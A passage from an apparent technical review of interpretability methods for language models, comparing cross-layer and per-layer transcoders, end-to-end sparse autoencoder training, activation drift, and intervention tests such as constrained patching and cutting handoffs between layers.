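This share rose roughly linearly with depth for the PLTs, but for the CLT nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1. If it were spread evenly across the model's 26 layers, those two would contribute about 8%.

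Some of the difference comes from how features are assigned to layers. A CLT feature that reads at layer 1 and writes at layer 20 counts toward layer 1, while a PLT feature that writes at layer 20 counts toward layer 20. Correct merging would also move attribution to earlier layers. But it could explain nearly all of the attribution only if the model had already formed almost every concept relevant to its next word by layer 1, which is hard to believe for prompts this varied. Shortcuts are a better explanation for such an extreme result.

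The collapse may still reflect this particular CLT more than CLTs in general. The two dictionaries came from different groups, so the comparison is less controlled than the one in GPT-2. Anthropic's CLT for the 18-layer model doesn't show the same collapse. In its graph for the acronym "DAG", the features for the word "Analytics" act mostly through features that help to spell out the acronym, which Ameisen and colleagues place in layer 13 and beyond. That CLT had 10 million features and was trained much more.

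### Two explanations of a memorized licence

The two methods conflict most clearly over a piece of text that Gemma 2 2B has memorized. The MIT licence, a very common software licence, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Lange and colleagues asked why the model predicts "sell" after "or".

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features on the word "or" together push the probability of "sell" to nearly 100%. One group promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs in that form, such as "edit" or "build". The verb features receive input from the verbs earlier in the list, and the "sell" features receive input from a larger circuit that recognizes "and/or" and a software-licence context. The "sell" features also receive input directly from the licence's words, and these direct connections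 may be the memorized part. On this account, the model uses its general grammar and adds a small correction from memory.

The CLT graph also has a feature for saying "sell", and another that fires at the commas in this particular list. But both connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1, which either identify single tokens or fire on everything. The graph has no counterpart to the verb features. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that the model had memorized the whole passage and used no grammar.

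Lange and colleagues then checked whether the verb features were specific to the licence. They had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features fired at the expected positions in 11 of the 20 lists and in none of the controls. They also steered two of the features, setting each to −0.7 times its normal activation, and the model wrote "selling" instead of "sell". The same features were active in a licence they had made up, and steering them moved the predictions toward words like "publishing" and "licensing".

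The steering results are weaker evidence than they look. One of the two features is in layer 22 and the other is in layer 25, the last layer. A feature in the last layer writes almost directly to the logits, so reversing it is bound to lower the logits of the words it promotes. Ameisen and colleagues similarly warn that when attention patterns are frozen, steering is nearly certain to produce the direct effects in a graph, so only the indirect effects really test the graph. The activation results are more informative. A feature that fires on the invented licence and on unrelated lists can't be part of the memory of one document, so a CLT would be wrong to merge it into a feature for the MIT licence. But the features missed nine of the 20 lists, so "list of present-tense verbs" is at best an approximate label.

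### Whether the CLT just missed a feature

A reader suggested a simpler explanation for the licence case: all dictionaries miss some features, and this CLT happened to miss one. Lange replied that CLTs miss such features systematically because the sparsity loss rewards solutions without them, and that the team was working on more case studies.

One prompt isn't enough to distinguish a systematic bias from a gap in one dictionary. A better test would count how many PLT features with confirmed effects in the original network have no counterpart in a CLT of matched size and sparsity. If the sparsity argument is right, missing features should be more common where an earlier feature could predict them. No published study appears to have done this. The original work came from a one-week research sprint. ICML lists the paper for 2026 without specifying the main track or a workshop, and the abstract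 still describes the language-model evidence as preliminary.

In the discussion of the post, Lange mentioned that CLTs fail on memorized sequences, and that the team couldn't yet explain why. This seems to go against the theory, because if CLTs are good at lookup tables, they should do best on memorized text, where the next word follows from the preceding ones. The failure might have an unrelated cause, such as attention, which neither kind of transcoder replaces. Even so, "CLTs prefer to memorize" isn't a complete account of what they do.

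*Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, a case study from the interpretability company Goodfire, found narrow features in a CLT but doesn't establish that the CLT skipped steps. It examined how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. As Lindsey and colleagues describe the results in the Neuronpedia follow-up, one feature fired only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers. Others promoted large numbers whatever the starting year was. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The circuit differed somewhat from the one earlier researchers had found by other methods, largely because some of the features responded to so few inputs. A lookup table needs features this specific, but a PLT could learn them too, so we can't infer from them whether the CLT left out a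 layer.

### Whether the PLT invented the steps

The comparison with PLTs assumes that the PLT graph is closer to the truth, which may be wrong. Lange and colleagues point out that Gemma might use a shallow lookup for the MIT licence, in which case the CLT graph is right and the PLT graph includes intermediate steps that Gemma doesn't compute.

PLTs do have a bias in that direction. They must describe each layer's output separately, even when several layers build one feature in parallel, so the graph may show a sequence of steps where the network has none. For the first row of the table of Copenhagen examples above, PLTs would need a feature at each layer. If the second feature happened to read the direction that the first one writes, the graph would show an edge between them, although the original network's second layer uses only the token.

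For the licence, the evidence favours the PLTs on one point. The verb features fire on text that the model can't have memorized, so the information they detect is present in the original network's residual stream. This doesn't show that the original network uses that information to choose "sell" in the real licence, because it could track verb forms all the time and still complete this passage from memory.

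Neither method was clearly better in a broader comparison. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the 18-layer model and its local replacement models, and found that CLTs and PLTs predicted the direction of the original model's response about equally well. The PLTs had smaller errors one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest dictionaries their errors grew slightly faster over the following layers, possibly because errors have fewer chances to compound along a CLT's shorter paths.

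## Training on final outputs and the drift of later activations

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can skip steps in the original network's computation even though their training requires them to match every layer's activations. Training a replacement on the network's final output alone usually makes its output more accurate, but lets its intermediate activations differ from the network's.

### What each objective rewards

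The usual training objective penalizes the squared error in each activation, regardless of how much that error affects the output. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, the cross-layer transcoders explained 85% to 95% of the variance in MLP outputs on average, but classification got worse when the transcoders replaced every MLP at every position.

End-to-end training passes the replacement's output through the rest of the network, whose weights stay frozen. The loss is the KL divergence between the resulting output distribution and the original network's, plus a sparsity penalty.

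Suppose a network's first layer produces three numbers, $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$, and its second layer computes

$$\text{ReLU}(h_1) + \text{ReLU}(h_2).$$

The second layer ignores $h_3$. On one input, the original first layer produces (3, 0, 5). Two replacements for that layer, A and B, produce different states:

| First layer | State | First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Squared distance from original state |
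|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 0, 5) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Replacement A | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| Replacement B | (0, 3, 5) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 18 |

Both replacements have zero output error, as an exact reconstruction would, so end-to-end training does not favor any of the three. Replacement A drops a number that the second layer does not use. Replacement B gets the answer from a neuron that is inactive in the original on this input, so its mechanism is wrong. The local objective penalizes both, but A more than B.

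### The first end-to-end SAEs

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, introduced this kind of training for SAEs in a frozen network. Earlier researchers had trained sparse codebooks end to end, but they changed the network's own weights too. Braun and colleagues recognized that an SAE trained this way might use a transformation in a later layer that the network normally leaves unused or uses for something else. They therefore compared local training and end-to-end training with a scheme that adds a downstream reconstruction loss:

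$$L = L_{\text{KL}} + L_{\text{sparsity}} + \frac{\beta}{L_n - l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L_n-1}\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|^2.$$

Here $l$ is the layer with the SAE, $L_n$ is the number of layers, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term. At a later layer $k$, $a^{(k)}$ is the activation vector without the SAE and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ is the vector with it. The loss doesn't penalize errors at layer $l$ itself, so the SAE can still leave out information there.

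The main comparison used three SAEs on the residual stream before layer 6 of GPT-2 small. All three increased cross-entropy, the average negative log probability of the correct next token, by similar amounts.

| Training | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream loss | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

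The end-to-end SAE needed fewer than half as many active features as the local one, but its reconstruction error was much larger at every later layer. Adding the downstream loss removed most of this drift, and in the later layers the error was almost the same as the local SAE's.

This correction made predictions only slightly worse than end-to-end training alone. In a second comparison, of SAEs with about 40 active features each, cross-entropy rose by 0.228 with local training, 0.099 with end-to-end training and 0.124 with the downstream loss added. Training took 4 hours 45 minutes for the local SAE, 11 hours 20 minutes for the end-to-end SAE and 11 hours 24 minutes with the downstream loss. The extra term adds a coefficient to tune, and Braun and colleagues warn that it may encourage features that matter less to the output.

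End-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds learned quite different features, while SAEs trained locally or with the downstream loss learned similar ones. This suggests that many sets of features can produce the same output through different intermediate activations.

### How much of the drift is a change of scale

Some of the drift occurs because the reconstructed activations are shorter than the originals. At layer 6, ignoring the first token, the average ratio of reconstructed to original length was 0.92 for the local SAE, 0.31 for the end-to-end SAE and 0.56 for the SAE trained with the downstream loss. The network can still use the shortened activations because each later layer normalizes the stream before processing it.

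Shrinking the stream still increases later layers' share of it. Suppose the stream has length 10 and the next layer adds a vector of length 2 in the same direction. That vector makes up 2/12, or 17%, of the sum. If the SAE shrinks the stream to length 3.1, the next layer still adds 2 because its normalized input is the same, and its vector now makes up 2/5.1, or 39%, of the sum.

Braun and colleagues normalized the activations and compared them again. The end-to-end SAEs fitted much better, but the overall pattern stayed the same, so shrinkage explains only part of the drift. The directions of the end-to-end reconstructions were also less accurate than those of the local SAE, although the local SAE had about twice as many active features.

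The smaller activation errors under the downstream loss are good evidence that the later layers receive inputs closer to the correct ones. They don't prove that the replacement uses the original network's mechanism, because a replacement can match every activation and still skip a layer, as the CLT for the Boolean network did.

### Most of the gain comes from a short correction

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that SAEs can gain most of the benefit of end-to-end training without using it from the start. He trained SAEs locally, then used a combined loss of KL divergence and local reconstruction error for only the last 25 million tokens. This closed 20% to 50% of the cross-entropy gap that remained after local training. In Gemma 2 2B, this method matched or beat using the combined loss throughout, except at the sparsest setting.

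Much of the error in locally trained SAEs seems to have a simple common cause. A rank-2 adjustment to an SAE's weights gave more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning, and combining different corrections added little. A large improvement in output accuracy therefore doesn't require a new set of features.

Karvonen also compared fine-tuning on KL divergence alone with fine-tuning on the combined loss. The effect on prediction was virtually the same, but reconstruction was significantly worse with KL alone. He attributes this to the many possible activation paths through the network, which Braun and colleagues had tried to limit.

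It is less clear whether end-to-end features are more useful. In Karvonen's tests, SAEs trained with the combined loss from the start scored notably lower than locally trained ones on several benchmarks, including one that measures whether a feature can change one fact about a city without changing others. He suspects that training on consecutive tokens, which end-to-end training requires, may explain some of the difference. He also notes that the benchmarks favour cleanly separated features, so an SAE that was more faithful to a messy network might score worse. Braun and colleagues' tests of end-to-end SAEs on subject-verb agreement were inconclusive.

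### Three ways to evaluate one replacement

When a replacement covers several layers, later parts of the replacement can also learn to correct errors made by earlier parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested for this in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained PLTs and CLTs on output KL divergence, with 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer, and evaluated them under three protocols:

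- With propagating errors, transcoders replace every MLP and read the stream that earlier transcoders have altered.
- With clean inputs, transcoders replace every MLP, but each one reads the stream from the original network.
- One layer at a time, a transcoder replaces a single MLP and the rest of the network stays unchanged.

If each transcoder computed exactly what its MLP computes, the altered stream would equal the original and all three protocols would give the original output. Transcoders whose errors cancel would fail this test. Suppose the stream starts at 1 and each of two MLPs adds a copy of what it reads, so the stream goes from 1 to 2 to 4. The first transcoder adds only half of what it reads, and the second adds five-thirds of what it reads.

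| Protocol | Calculation | Final value (should be 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Propagating errors | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, then 1.5 + 2.5 | 4 |
| Clean inputs | 1 + 0.5 + (5/3 × 2) | 4.83 |
| Only the first MLP replaced | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, then 1.5 + 1.5 | 3 |
| Only the second MLP replaced | 1 + 1 = 2, then 2 + 3.33 | 5.33 |

The pair is perfect with propagating errors and wrong everywhere else. Bushnaq and colleagues found the same pattern in real PLTs, measured by the increase in cross-entropy:

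| Protocol in training | Result under the same protocol | Result under another protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Propagating errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 with clean inputs |
| Clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with propagating errors |
| One layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four MLPs replaced |

An increase of 0.18 lowers the typical probability of the correct token to 84% of its original value, and an increase of 2.9 lowers it to under 6%. CLTs were similarly brittle.

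A gap between protocols can arise without a wrong mechanism, because even good approximations make small errors that accumulate when all the MLPs are replaced. This accumulation could explain much of the failure of PLTs that were trained on clean inputs and then run on altered ones. It can't explain why PLTs trained with propagating errors did so badly on clean inputs, which contain no accumulated error. These PLTs had learned either to cancel earlier errors or to work on streams unlike the original network's. Either way, they don't reproduce the MLPs on the inputs the MLPs receive there. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these PLTs learned a compensatory strategy.

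Their own method, which divides the network's weights into parts instead of fitting new functions to its layers, scored between 0.32 and 0.42 under all three protocols. Its scores are stable partly because its training already includes many kinds of partial replacement. The best PLTs still beat it under the protocol they were trained on.

These figures come from one small network and from transcoders trained with no penalty on activation errors, so they shouldn't be applied directly to the CLTs and PLTs used in most circuit tracing, which learn to reconstruct activations. Local reconstruction also gave more repeatable features in this network. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each feature with its closest counterpart from a run with another seed and averaged the cosine similarities. The average for PLTs was 0.81 with local training and 0.44 with end-to-end training, while the average for CLTs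 was 0.61 with local training and 0.35 with end-to-end training.

### When a changed state means a changed path

Drift shows that later layers received a different state, but they may have processed it in the same way. To separate these cases, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, define a behavioural null-space. For a function $\psi$ and a set of states $X$, it contains every change $v$ that never affects the result:

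$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x)\ \text{for all } x \in X\}.$$

Grant and colleagues consider such changes harmless to claims about $\psi$ as a whole. Changes are harmful when they activate hidden pathways, meaning computations that the network doesn't use on natural inputs, or when they alter behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't measure. They stress that whether a change is harmful depends on the claim, because a change that doesn't affect the final result can still alter the steps inside $\psi$.

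In the three-number example, Replacement B's change of (−3, 3, 0) leaves the output at 3 on the one input in the table, so it belongs to the null-space of the whole second layer. But it moves the computation from one neuron to the other, while Replacement A's change of (0, 0, −5) affects neither neuron. A researcher has to look inside the second layer to distinguish the two replacements.

Braun and colleagues found a harmless difference like A's in GPT-2. Before layer 10, activations vary most along one direction, mainly because of extreme values at the first token. At other positions, an SAE trained with the downstream loss reproduced the value along this direction poorly, with a correlation of 0.26. The network hardly used that value. Replacing it with the value from another text changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than the same replacement did along any of the other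 29 leading directions.

The local SAE preserved this direction and had a cluster of 593 features that pointed partly away from it. The other SAE had only two features in the corresponding region, so ignoring the direction gave a cleaner dictionary. But the downstream penalty in this experiment was 50 times weaker than at layer 6. A stronger penalty would probably have forced that SAE to reconstruct the direction, because the residual stream carries it to later layers whether or not they use it. Braun and colleagues didn't measure how much of the drift in their end-to-end SAEs was harmless in this way.

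The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is harmless. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, but an intervention on the activations could trigger them. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to identify which interventions had depended on the pathways to produce the expected answer.

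They then asked whether these interventions moved activations farther from the network's normal range. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 means that a measure separates right from wrong mechanisms no better than chance. The scores fell below 0.5 because interventions that worked through a hidden pathway tended to stay closer to normal activations than those that worked properly. These measures compare an activation with typical activations, while Braun and colleagues compared it with the original activation on the same text, so the result applies only indirectly to SAE drift.

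Liu and Chen got better results by testing the later layers. They limited each later neuron to the range it normally has when the network gives the same answer, and measured how much support for the answer disappeared. In the three-number example, suppose any positive output counts as the same answer, and for this answer the first neuron normally lies between 0.1 and 5 while the second stays at zero. The test would reduce Replacement B's output from 3 to 0.1 and leave Replacement A's at 3. In the language models, the test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the score fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing combinations of neurons raised it to 0.73–0.85 in most of those cases, but it was still 0.48 on the pronoun task in the 7-billion-parameter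 Qwen2.5.

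## Intervention tests in the original network

Even when a replacement model matches the original network's outputs, activations or derivatives, the original may not take the steps that an attribution graph shows. Researchers can test those steps by intervening in the original network. If a graph shows feature A exciting feature B, suppressing A should weaken B. These tests provide the most direct evidence available for a graph, but some of the expected effects would appear even if the replacement model had learned nothing about the network.

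### Suppressing a feature in a network that doesn't contain it

The original network has no transcoder features to switch off, so researchers change its MLP outputs instead. Suppose feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ on a prompt and writes to layer $\ell$ with decoder vector $d_s^{\ell}$. To multiply the feature by a factor $M$, researchers add the corresponding change to the MLP's own output:

$$y^{\ell}_{\text{new}} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a_s\,d_s^{\ell}.$$

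Multiplying a feature's activation by 0 ablates the feature, by −1 reverses it, and by 5 boosts it. Researchers then run the rest of the original network and look at the output probabilities. They also apply the encoders of later features to the altered residual stream to see how strongly those features would now activate.

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graph for the acronym "DAG" by reversing groups of features. Reversing the features for "Digital" or for "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA", as the graph predicts.

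Another test examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph has one pathway for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the last-digit pathway and left the size pathways mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98 instead of 95, and the final 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, although 6 + 6 would give a final 2. The graph correctly predicted which pathway would change, but adding the remaining digit to itself explained only the first answer.

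### How naive steering counts an effect twice

A feature of a per-layer transcoder (PLT) writes to one layer, so the formula above is enough. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature writes to several layers, so running the network and applying the change at each one in turn can count the same effect twice.

Suppose a CLT feature contributes 1 to the output of layer 2 and 1 to the output of layer 3. In the original network, layer 3 might produce its 1 by copying layer 2's output or by computing it from the input token without using layer 2. Suppressing the feature should reduce both contributions to 0.

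| Method | Layers 2 and 3 if layer 3 copies layer 2 | Layers 2 and 3 if layer 3 uses the token |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Subtract 1 at each layer during the run | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Fix both outputs in advance | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Fix layer 2 only | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

If layer 3 copies layer 2, removing the contribution at layer 2 already brings layer 3 down to 0, and subtracting another 1 at layer 3 takes it to −1. The error grows with the number of layers. If ten layers each copied the output of the layer before, adding 1 at every layer would give outputs of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, which sum to 55 instead of the intended 10.

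### Constrained and iterative patching

Ameisen and colleagues avoid double counting with constrained patching:

1. Run the original network on the prompt and record every MLP output and attention pattern.
2. Choose a range of layers in which to change the feature's contributions.
3. Within the range, set each MLP output to its recorded value plus the feature's change, and don't let the MLP recompute it.
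4. Run the layers after the range normally, but keep the attention patterns at their recorded values.

The choice of range matters because the MLPs inside it can't respond to the intervention. Ending the range early leaves out the feature's contributions to later layers, as in the last row of the table, while ending it late blocks more of the network's own responses. If the range covered every layer, no MLP could respond, and the experiment wouldn't test how the MLPs compute.

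Researchers can use the graph to predict how the effect should depend on the range of layers. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features act mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing them to level off before layer 13, then shrink as the range extended over the layers that needed to respond. This prediction is more demanding than one that specifies only the direction in which the output will change.

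Iterative patching lets features inside the range respond to the intervention. After changing a layer-1 feature, the researcher recomputes the features at layer 2, uses their new values to compute layer 3, and so on to the end of the range. The original network then continues from the resulting residual stream. Errors can build up because each layer encodes and decodes the altered activations again.

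Iterative patching also gives weaker evidence about mechanism because the transcoders compute the responses inside the range. If a transcoder has learned the wrong response, the intervention will include that error. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking the edges of a graph. Hanna and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* library uses iterative patching by default, so users must select constrained patching for the stricter test.

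### Effects that are almost guaranteed

Even with constrained patching, some predictions can hardly fail. Suppose the range covers every layer at which source $s$ writes before target $t$ reads. The MLP outputs in the range are fixed except for the change the researcher adds, and frozen attention carries that change forward linearly. Apart from any change in normalization, the target's preactivation must change by

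$$\Delta h_t = (M-1)\,A_{s\to t},$$

where $A_{s\to t}$ is the edge in the graph. In the earlier made-up example, a target had a preactivation of 5.0, of which one source supplied 4.5. Ablating the source leaves 0.5, and reversing it leaves −4.0.

This result doesn't depend on how the original MLPs work. A transcoder with random weights would also pass the test, because the same encoder and decoder vectors determine both the prediction and the measurement. Ameisen and colleagues therefore say the test gives the direct effect "for free".

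Knock-on effects are more informative. Suppose a graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the probability of a word. A researcher suppresses A and ends the range just before B's layer. B's preactivation falls automatically, but C falls as predicted only if the original MLP at B's layer then writes less of what C reads. If the transcoder misrepresents that MLP, C may stay the same.

Part of the fall in C can also be automatic if A has a direct edge to C. The researcher should subtract that part before counting the rest as evidence. This matters especially for CLTs, because a shortcut feature replaces a chain of steps with direct edges. A graph made of shortcuts contains fewer knock-on effects, so it yields fewer predictions that an intervention could refute.

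### Grouped features and tuned strengths

Ameisen and colleagues describe the validation in their case studies as "very coarse". They usually change a group of features together and check whether other groups and the output move in the expected direction. This doesn't test the sizes the graph gives to edges, so an edge of 4.5 and an edge of 0.5 can both pass.

They also choose the strength of an intervention by experience. Setting features to zero often has too little effect on the output, so they use negative multiples of the original activations. When they add a feature that wasn't active, they often set it well above its typical activation. In the acronym example, reversing the feature that promotes "A" as the second letter had only a minor effect, so they changed the factor from −1 to −5. They attribute the minor effect to the "A" group having only one feature, while the "D" group has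 six, and to that feature acting on the output indirectly. This is plausible, but it is hard for a prediction to fail if a weak result leads to a stronger intervention.

The choice of layer range adds more freedom. For each group, the acronym experiments used the range that suppressed the output most. If there were ten possible ranges, each with an independent 5% chance of showing an effect by accident, at least one would show an effect about 40% of the time. Real ranges overlap, so the chance would be lower, but a fair comparison would still give random features the same choice of ranges.

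Other researchers also tune the strength of their interventions. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language features in transcoders for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model by suppressing one language's features and boosting another's. The researchers tried whole-number strengths up to 20 and chose 13 because it gave the best accuracy. Ablation alone had little effect on many prompts. They could identify causal groups of features for only seven words, including "dog", "run" and "red".

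A strong intervention can show that a direction can control an output, but it is weaker evidence that the network relies on that direction at its normal strength.

### Ablating every feature on 20 prompts

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in their 18-layer model's graphs for 20 prompts, to avoid choosing which edges to test. They first compared each feature's influence on the output, calculated from the graph, with the change in output probabilities when they ablated it. Influence through all paths predicted the change better than the feature's direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

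They then looked at pairs of features. For a source at layer $i$, they used constrained patching from layer $i$ to layer $i+2$ and measured how much each later feature's activation changed as a fraction of its original value. The Spearman correlation with influence in the graph averaged 0.72. This measure compares two rankings, and for $n$ pairs without ties it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

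where $d_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $k$. Suppose a graph gives four pairs influences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and ablation changes the targets by 4%, 2%, 3% and 1%. The middle two are in the wrong order, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. The result would be the same if every change were ten times larger.

A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs identify which features matter to each other, but weaker evidence that they show how those features matter. Graph influence has no sign, so Ameisen and colleagues took the absolute value of each change. A feature that weakened its target could therefore count as a success even where the graph showed it strengthening the target. The correlation also combines knock-on effects with direct effects on the next few layers, and those direct effects are nearly automatic. However, influence includes indirect paths through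 layers that the patch held fixed, which may have lowered the correlation. A separate correlation for pairs several layers apart would better show whether the original MLPs respond as the graph predicts.

### Perturbing both models and comparing their responses

The broadest test, which doesn't depend on a particular graph, is the comparison Ameisen and colleagues use to define mechanistic faithfulness, with attention frozen in both models. They used three kinds of perturbation: changing an earlier feature, adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, and adding a random direction to the stream. They consider changes to earlier features the most natural. Random directions may have little effect on the network, and the replacement is most sensitive to encoder vectors.

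With $\Delta_{\text{orig}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rep}}$ for the two responses, the usual definitions of cosine similarity and normalized error are

$$c = \frac{\Delta_{\text{orig}}\cdot\Delta_{\text{rep}}}{\|\Delta_{\text{orig}}\|\,\|\Delta_{\text{rep}}\|}, \qquad E = \frac{\|\Delta_{\text{rep}}-\Delta_{\text{orig}}\|^2}{\|\Delta_{\text{orig}}\|^2}.$$

One layer after the perturbation, the similarity was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. For the 10-million-feature CLT, the appendix gives similarities of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 across layers and kinds of perturbation. Over later layers, the similarity gradually fell and the error in the size of the response became far larger.

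The two measures are related. If the replacement's response is $r$ times as long as the original's,

$$E = 1 + r^2 - 2rc.$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $r = 1$, the error is 0.4, so the reported figures are consistent with responses of about the same length. If the similarity fell to 0.5 and the replacement's response became three times as long as the original's, the error would be 7, compared with 1 for a model that predicted no response at all. A replacement can therefore predict roughly the right direction for the response but be very wrong about its size.

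A similarity of 0.8 is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If the comparison uses the residual stream, the perturbation itself passes through both models and makes their responses look more alike. Suppose the perturbation has length 1 and the original MLP responds with a vector of length 0.75 at right angles to it. The total change in the original is then (1, 0.75). A transcoder that doesn't respond gives (1, 0), which has a similarity of 0.8 and an error of 0.36. This doesn't mean that the real transcoders failed to respond, but running the same test on a replacement whose features never respond would show how much of the 0.8 comes from the features' responses.

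Ameisen and colleagues give two likely causes for the decline over later layers. The first is that errors compound, because earlier errors alter the input to each layer. The second is normalization, which they suspect causes much of the error in size. The original network divides the residual stream by its current length before each layer reads it, while the local replacement model keeps dividing by the length recorded before the perturbation. If a perturbation doubles the stream's length without changing its direction, the original's later layers read the same input as before, but the replacement's layers read one twice as large. Some of the mismatch would then come from how researchers build the local model, not from what the transcoders learned.

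Larger CLTs reconstructed activations better, but their errors in the magnitude of the response were worse. They were about as accurate as smaller CLTs on its direction, with slight signs of decline in the largest. Lower reconstruction error is therefore not a reliable sign that a transcoder responds to changes as the network does. Jacobian similarity also appeared to decline as transcoders grew, although Lindsey and colleagues measured it on ordinary inputs.

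CLTs and PLTs predicted the direction of the perturbations' effects about equally well. Errors in size depend on how large the perturbation is, so to compare them, Ameisen and colleagues scaled the perturbations to change layer 6 by the same proportion. If shortcuts dominated the CLT's responses, it should have done clearly worse than the PLTs. The similar scores are some evidence against that extreme case in the 18-layer model, but an average over many perturbations could easily hide shortcuts in particular circuits.

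### Cutting the handoff between two layers

Suppressing a shortcut feature at every layer it writes to won't reveal the step it leaves out. Lange and colleagues propose a different test, which cuts the connection between an earlier layer and a later one. If the earlier layer reads $x$ and writes $y^1$, the later layer normally computes $f_2(x + y^1)$. The researcher gives it $x$ alone, but leaves $y^1$ in the residual stream for the rest of the network, and checks whether

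$$f_2(x) \approx f_2(x + y^1).$$

If two layers build a feature in parallel, changing the earlier layer's output should leave the later layer's contribution intact. If the later layer depends on an intermediate result from the earlier one, its contribution should change too. Removing a layer or neuron wouldn't distinguish these cases, because the network's output can weaken in both.

The Boolean network for $(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$ shows why cutting the handoff works better than suppressing a feature everywhere it writes. On the true input (1, −1, −1, 1), the original network's first layer sets $e$ and $h$ to 1, and its second layer combines them to set $i$ to 1. The CLT has one active feature, which reads the input and writes all three values. Leaving out bias terms, the possible interventions give these results:

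| Intervention | Original network's $i$ | $i$ according to the CLT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Suppress the feature's writes to both layers | 0 | 0 |
| Suppress its writes to the first layer only | ReLU(0 + 0 − 1) = 0 | 1 |
| Hide $e$ and $h$ from the second layer | ReLU(0 + 0 − 1) = 0 | 1 |
| Hide only $h$ | ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0 | 1 |

Suppressing the feature's writes to both layers removes $i$ by construction. Suppressing its writes to the first layer alone gives different results in the two models. The CLT's feature still writes $i$ directly, but the original network loses $i$ because its second layer needs $e$ and $h$. A researcher who looked only for a fall in $i$ could still mistake this result for confirmation of the shortcut. Hiding the intermediate values also distinguishes the two models, because the CLT's feature computes $i$ from $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. This intervention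 changes only what the second layer reads and doesn't depend on the feature's decoder vectors.

Cutting the handoff changes $i$ on only the four true inputs out of 16. On the other twelve, $i$ is zero with or without the handoff, so a researcher who tested only false inputs would miss the second step. On the false input (1, −1, 1, 1), adding the missing $h = 1$ to the second layer's input would turn $i$ on.

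Lange and colleagues call cutting the handoff between layers the cleanest causal test for distinguishing cross-layer superposition from a multi-step circuit. But the cut would also reduce the later layer's output if that layer only amplified what the earlier one wrote. Replacing the earlier layer's result with another value could help distinguish these cases. Suppose the earlier layer writes "Copenhagen" and a researcher changes what the later layer reads to "Zagreb". The later layer should still write "Copenhagen" if it builds the concept from the original token, "Zagreb" if it amplifies the earlier result, and "Croatia" if it derives the country from the city.

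The test is much harder in a language model. Each value in the Boolean network has its own direction, so a researcher can hide one without disturbing the others. Features in a language model overlap, and the researcher has to estimate the direction to remove. Hiding an entire MLP output would avoid that problem but might give the next layer an input unlike any it normally receives. Lange and colleagues demonstrated this intervention on the Boolean network and recommended it for larger models.

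### Separating direct and knock-on effects in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen's experiment on open models comes closer to testing an intermediate step. Their graphs for Qwen-3 suggest that a feature for a planned word, such as "accountant", activates features for saying "an", which then raise the probability of "an". But the "accountant" feature might instead raise that probability directly.

A feature counted as a planning feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten most activating texts. The researchers ablated these features on prompts where the model chose the correct article, and multiplied them by five where it chose the wrong one. When the correct article was "an", ablation lowered its probability and boosting raised it substantially, but neither had much effect when the correct article was "a".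 In the graphs, planning features also had a larger role in correct predictions of "an" than in failed ones, but not for "a", which models tend to choose anyway.

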